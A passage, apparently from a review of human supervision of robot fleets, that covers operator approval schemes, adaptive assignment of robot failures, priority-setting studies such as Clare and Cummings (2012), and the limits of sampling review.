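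Teammates may also need each other's approval. In the study by Fern and colleagues, a player who wanted a partner's drone had to request it, and the partner had to agree. Pairs scored 62% of the possible points with five drones and 55% with three. Nobody did the task alone, so the study doesn't show how much the second person added.

Software can also choose which operator handles each request. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) describes a method that assigns each robot failure to an operator based on its urgency, the operators' current workloads and how well each has handled earlier failures. The method significantly reduced robots' idle time compared with random assignment. Random assignment is easy to beat, and a stricter test would compare the method with giving each request to the first free operator.

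### Approving priorities instead of individual goals

An operator can avoid most requests by giving the fleet priorities and letting it choose goals that fit them. *HECTOR* (2026) describes a framework for large fleets of ground and aerial robots in which operators specify missions, cancel outdated objectives and adjust priorities. The factory operator might tell ten robots to prioritize survivors over mapping. This might take three minutes an hour, compared with 40 minutes for the 60 separate reviews it would replace.

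Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested part of this idea in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions. The planning software scored possible plans against five aims: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people had fixed scoring, ten could select one aim at a time, and ten could select any combination.

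People who could combine aims changed their choice of aims an average of 12.4 times, compared with 28.3 for those limited to one. Everyone still had to accept or reject the software's plans, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how busy they were, how long they spent comparing plans, or overall mission performance. The experiment therefore shows that operators adjust their aims less often when they can combine them, but not that they can supervise more vehicles.

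People who could combine aims answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups and rated their own performance higher. Only people limited to one aim broke the rules, and three of them destroyed a target while their orders forbade it.

Setting priorities hides the individual choices that follow from them. In this simulator, selecting only "area coverage" made the vehicles ignore the operator's own search tasks and stop tracking targets they had already found. One participant who could combine aims still complained, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me". In the factory, an operator who put survivors first might not see which rooms the robots had left unsearched, or how many pipes they had mistaken for survivors.

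Reviewing a sample of the changes afterwards would restore some of that view. If the ten robots make 60 goal changes an hour and the operator checks six at random, the reviews take 4 minutes. But if six of the 60 are bad, the sample will miss all of them about half the time. Sampling can eventually reveal that the priorities are producing bad choices, but usually too late to stop a particular robot from leaving a room unsearched.
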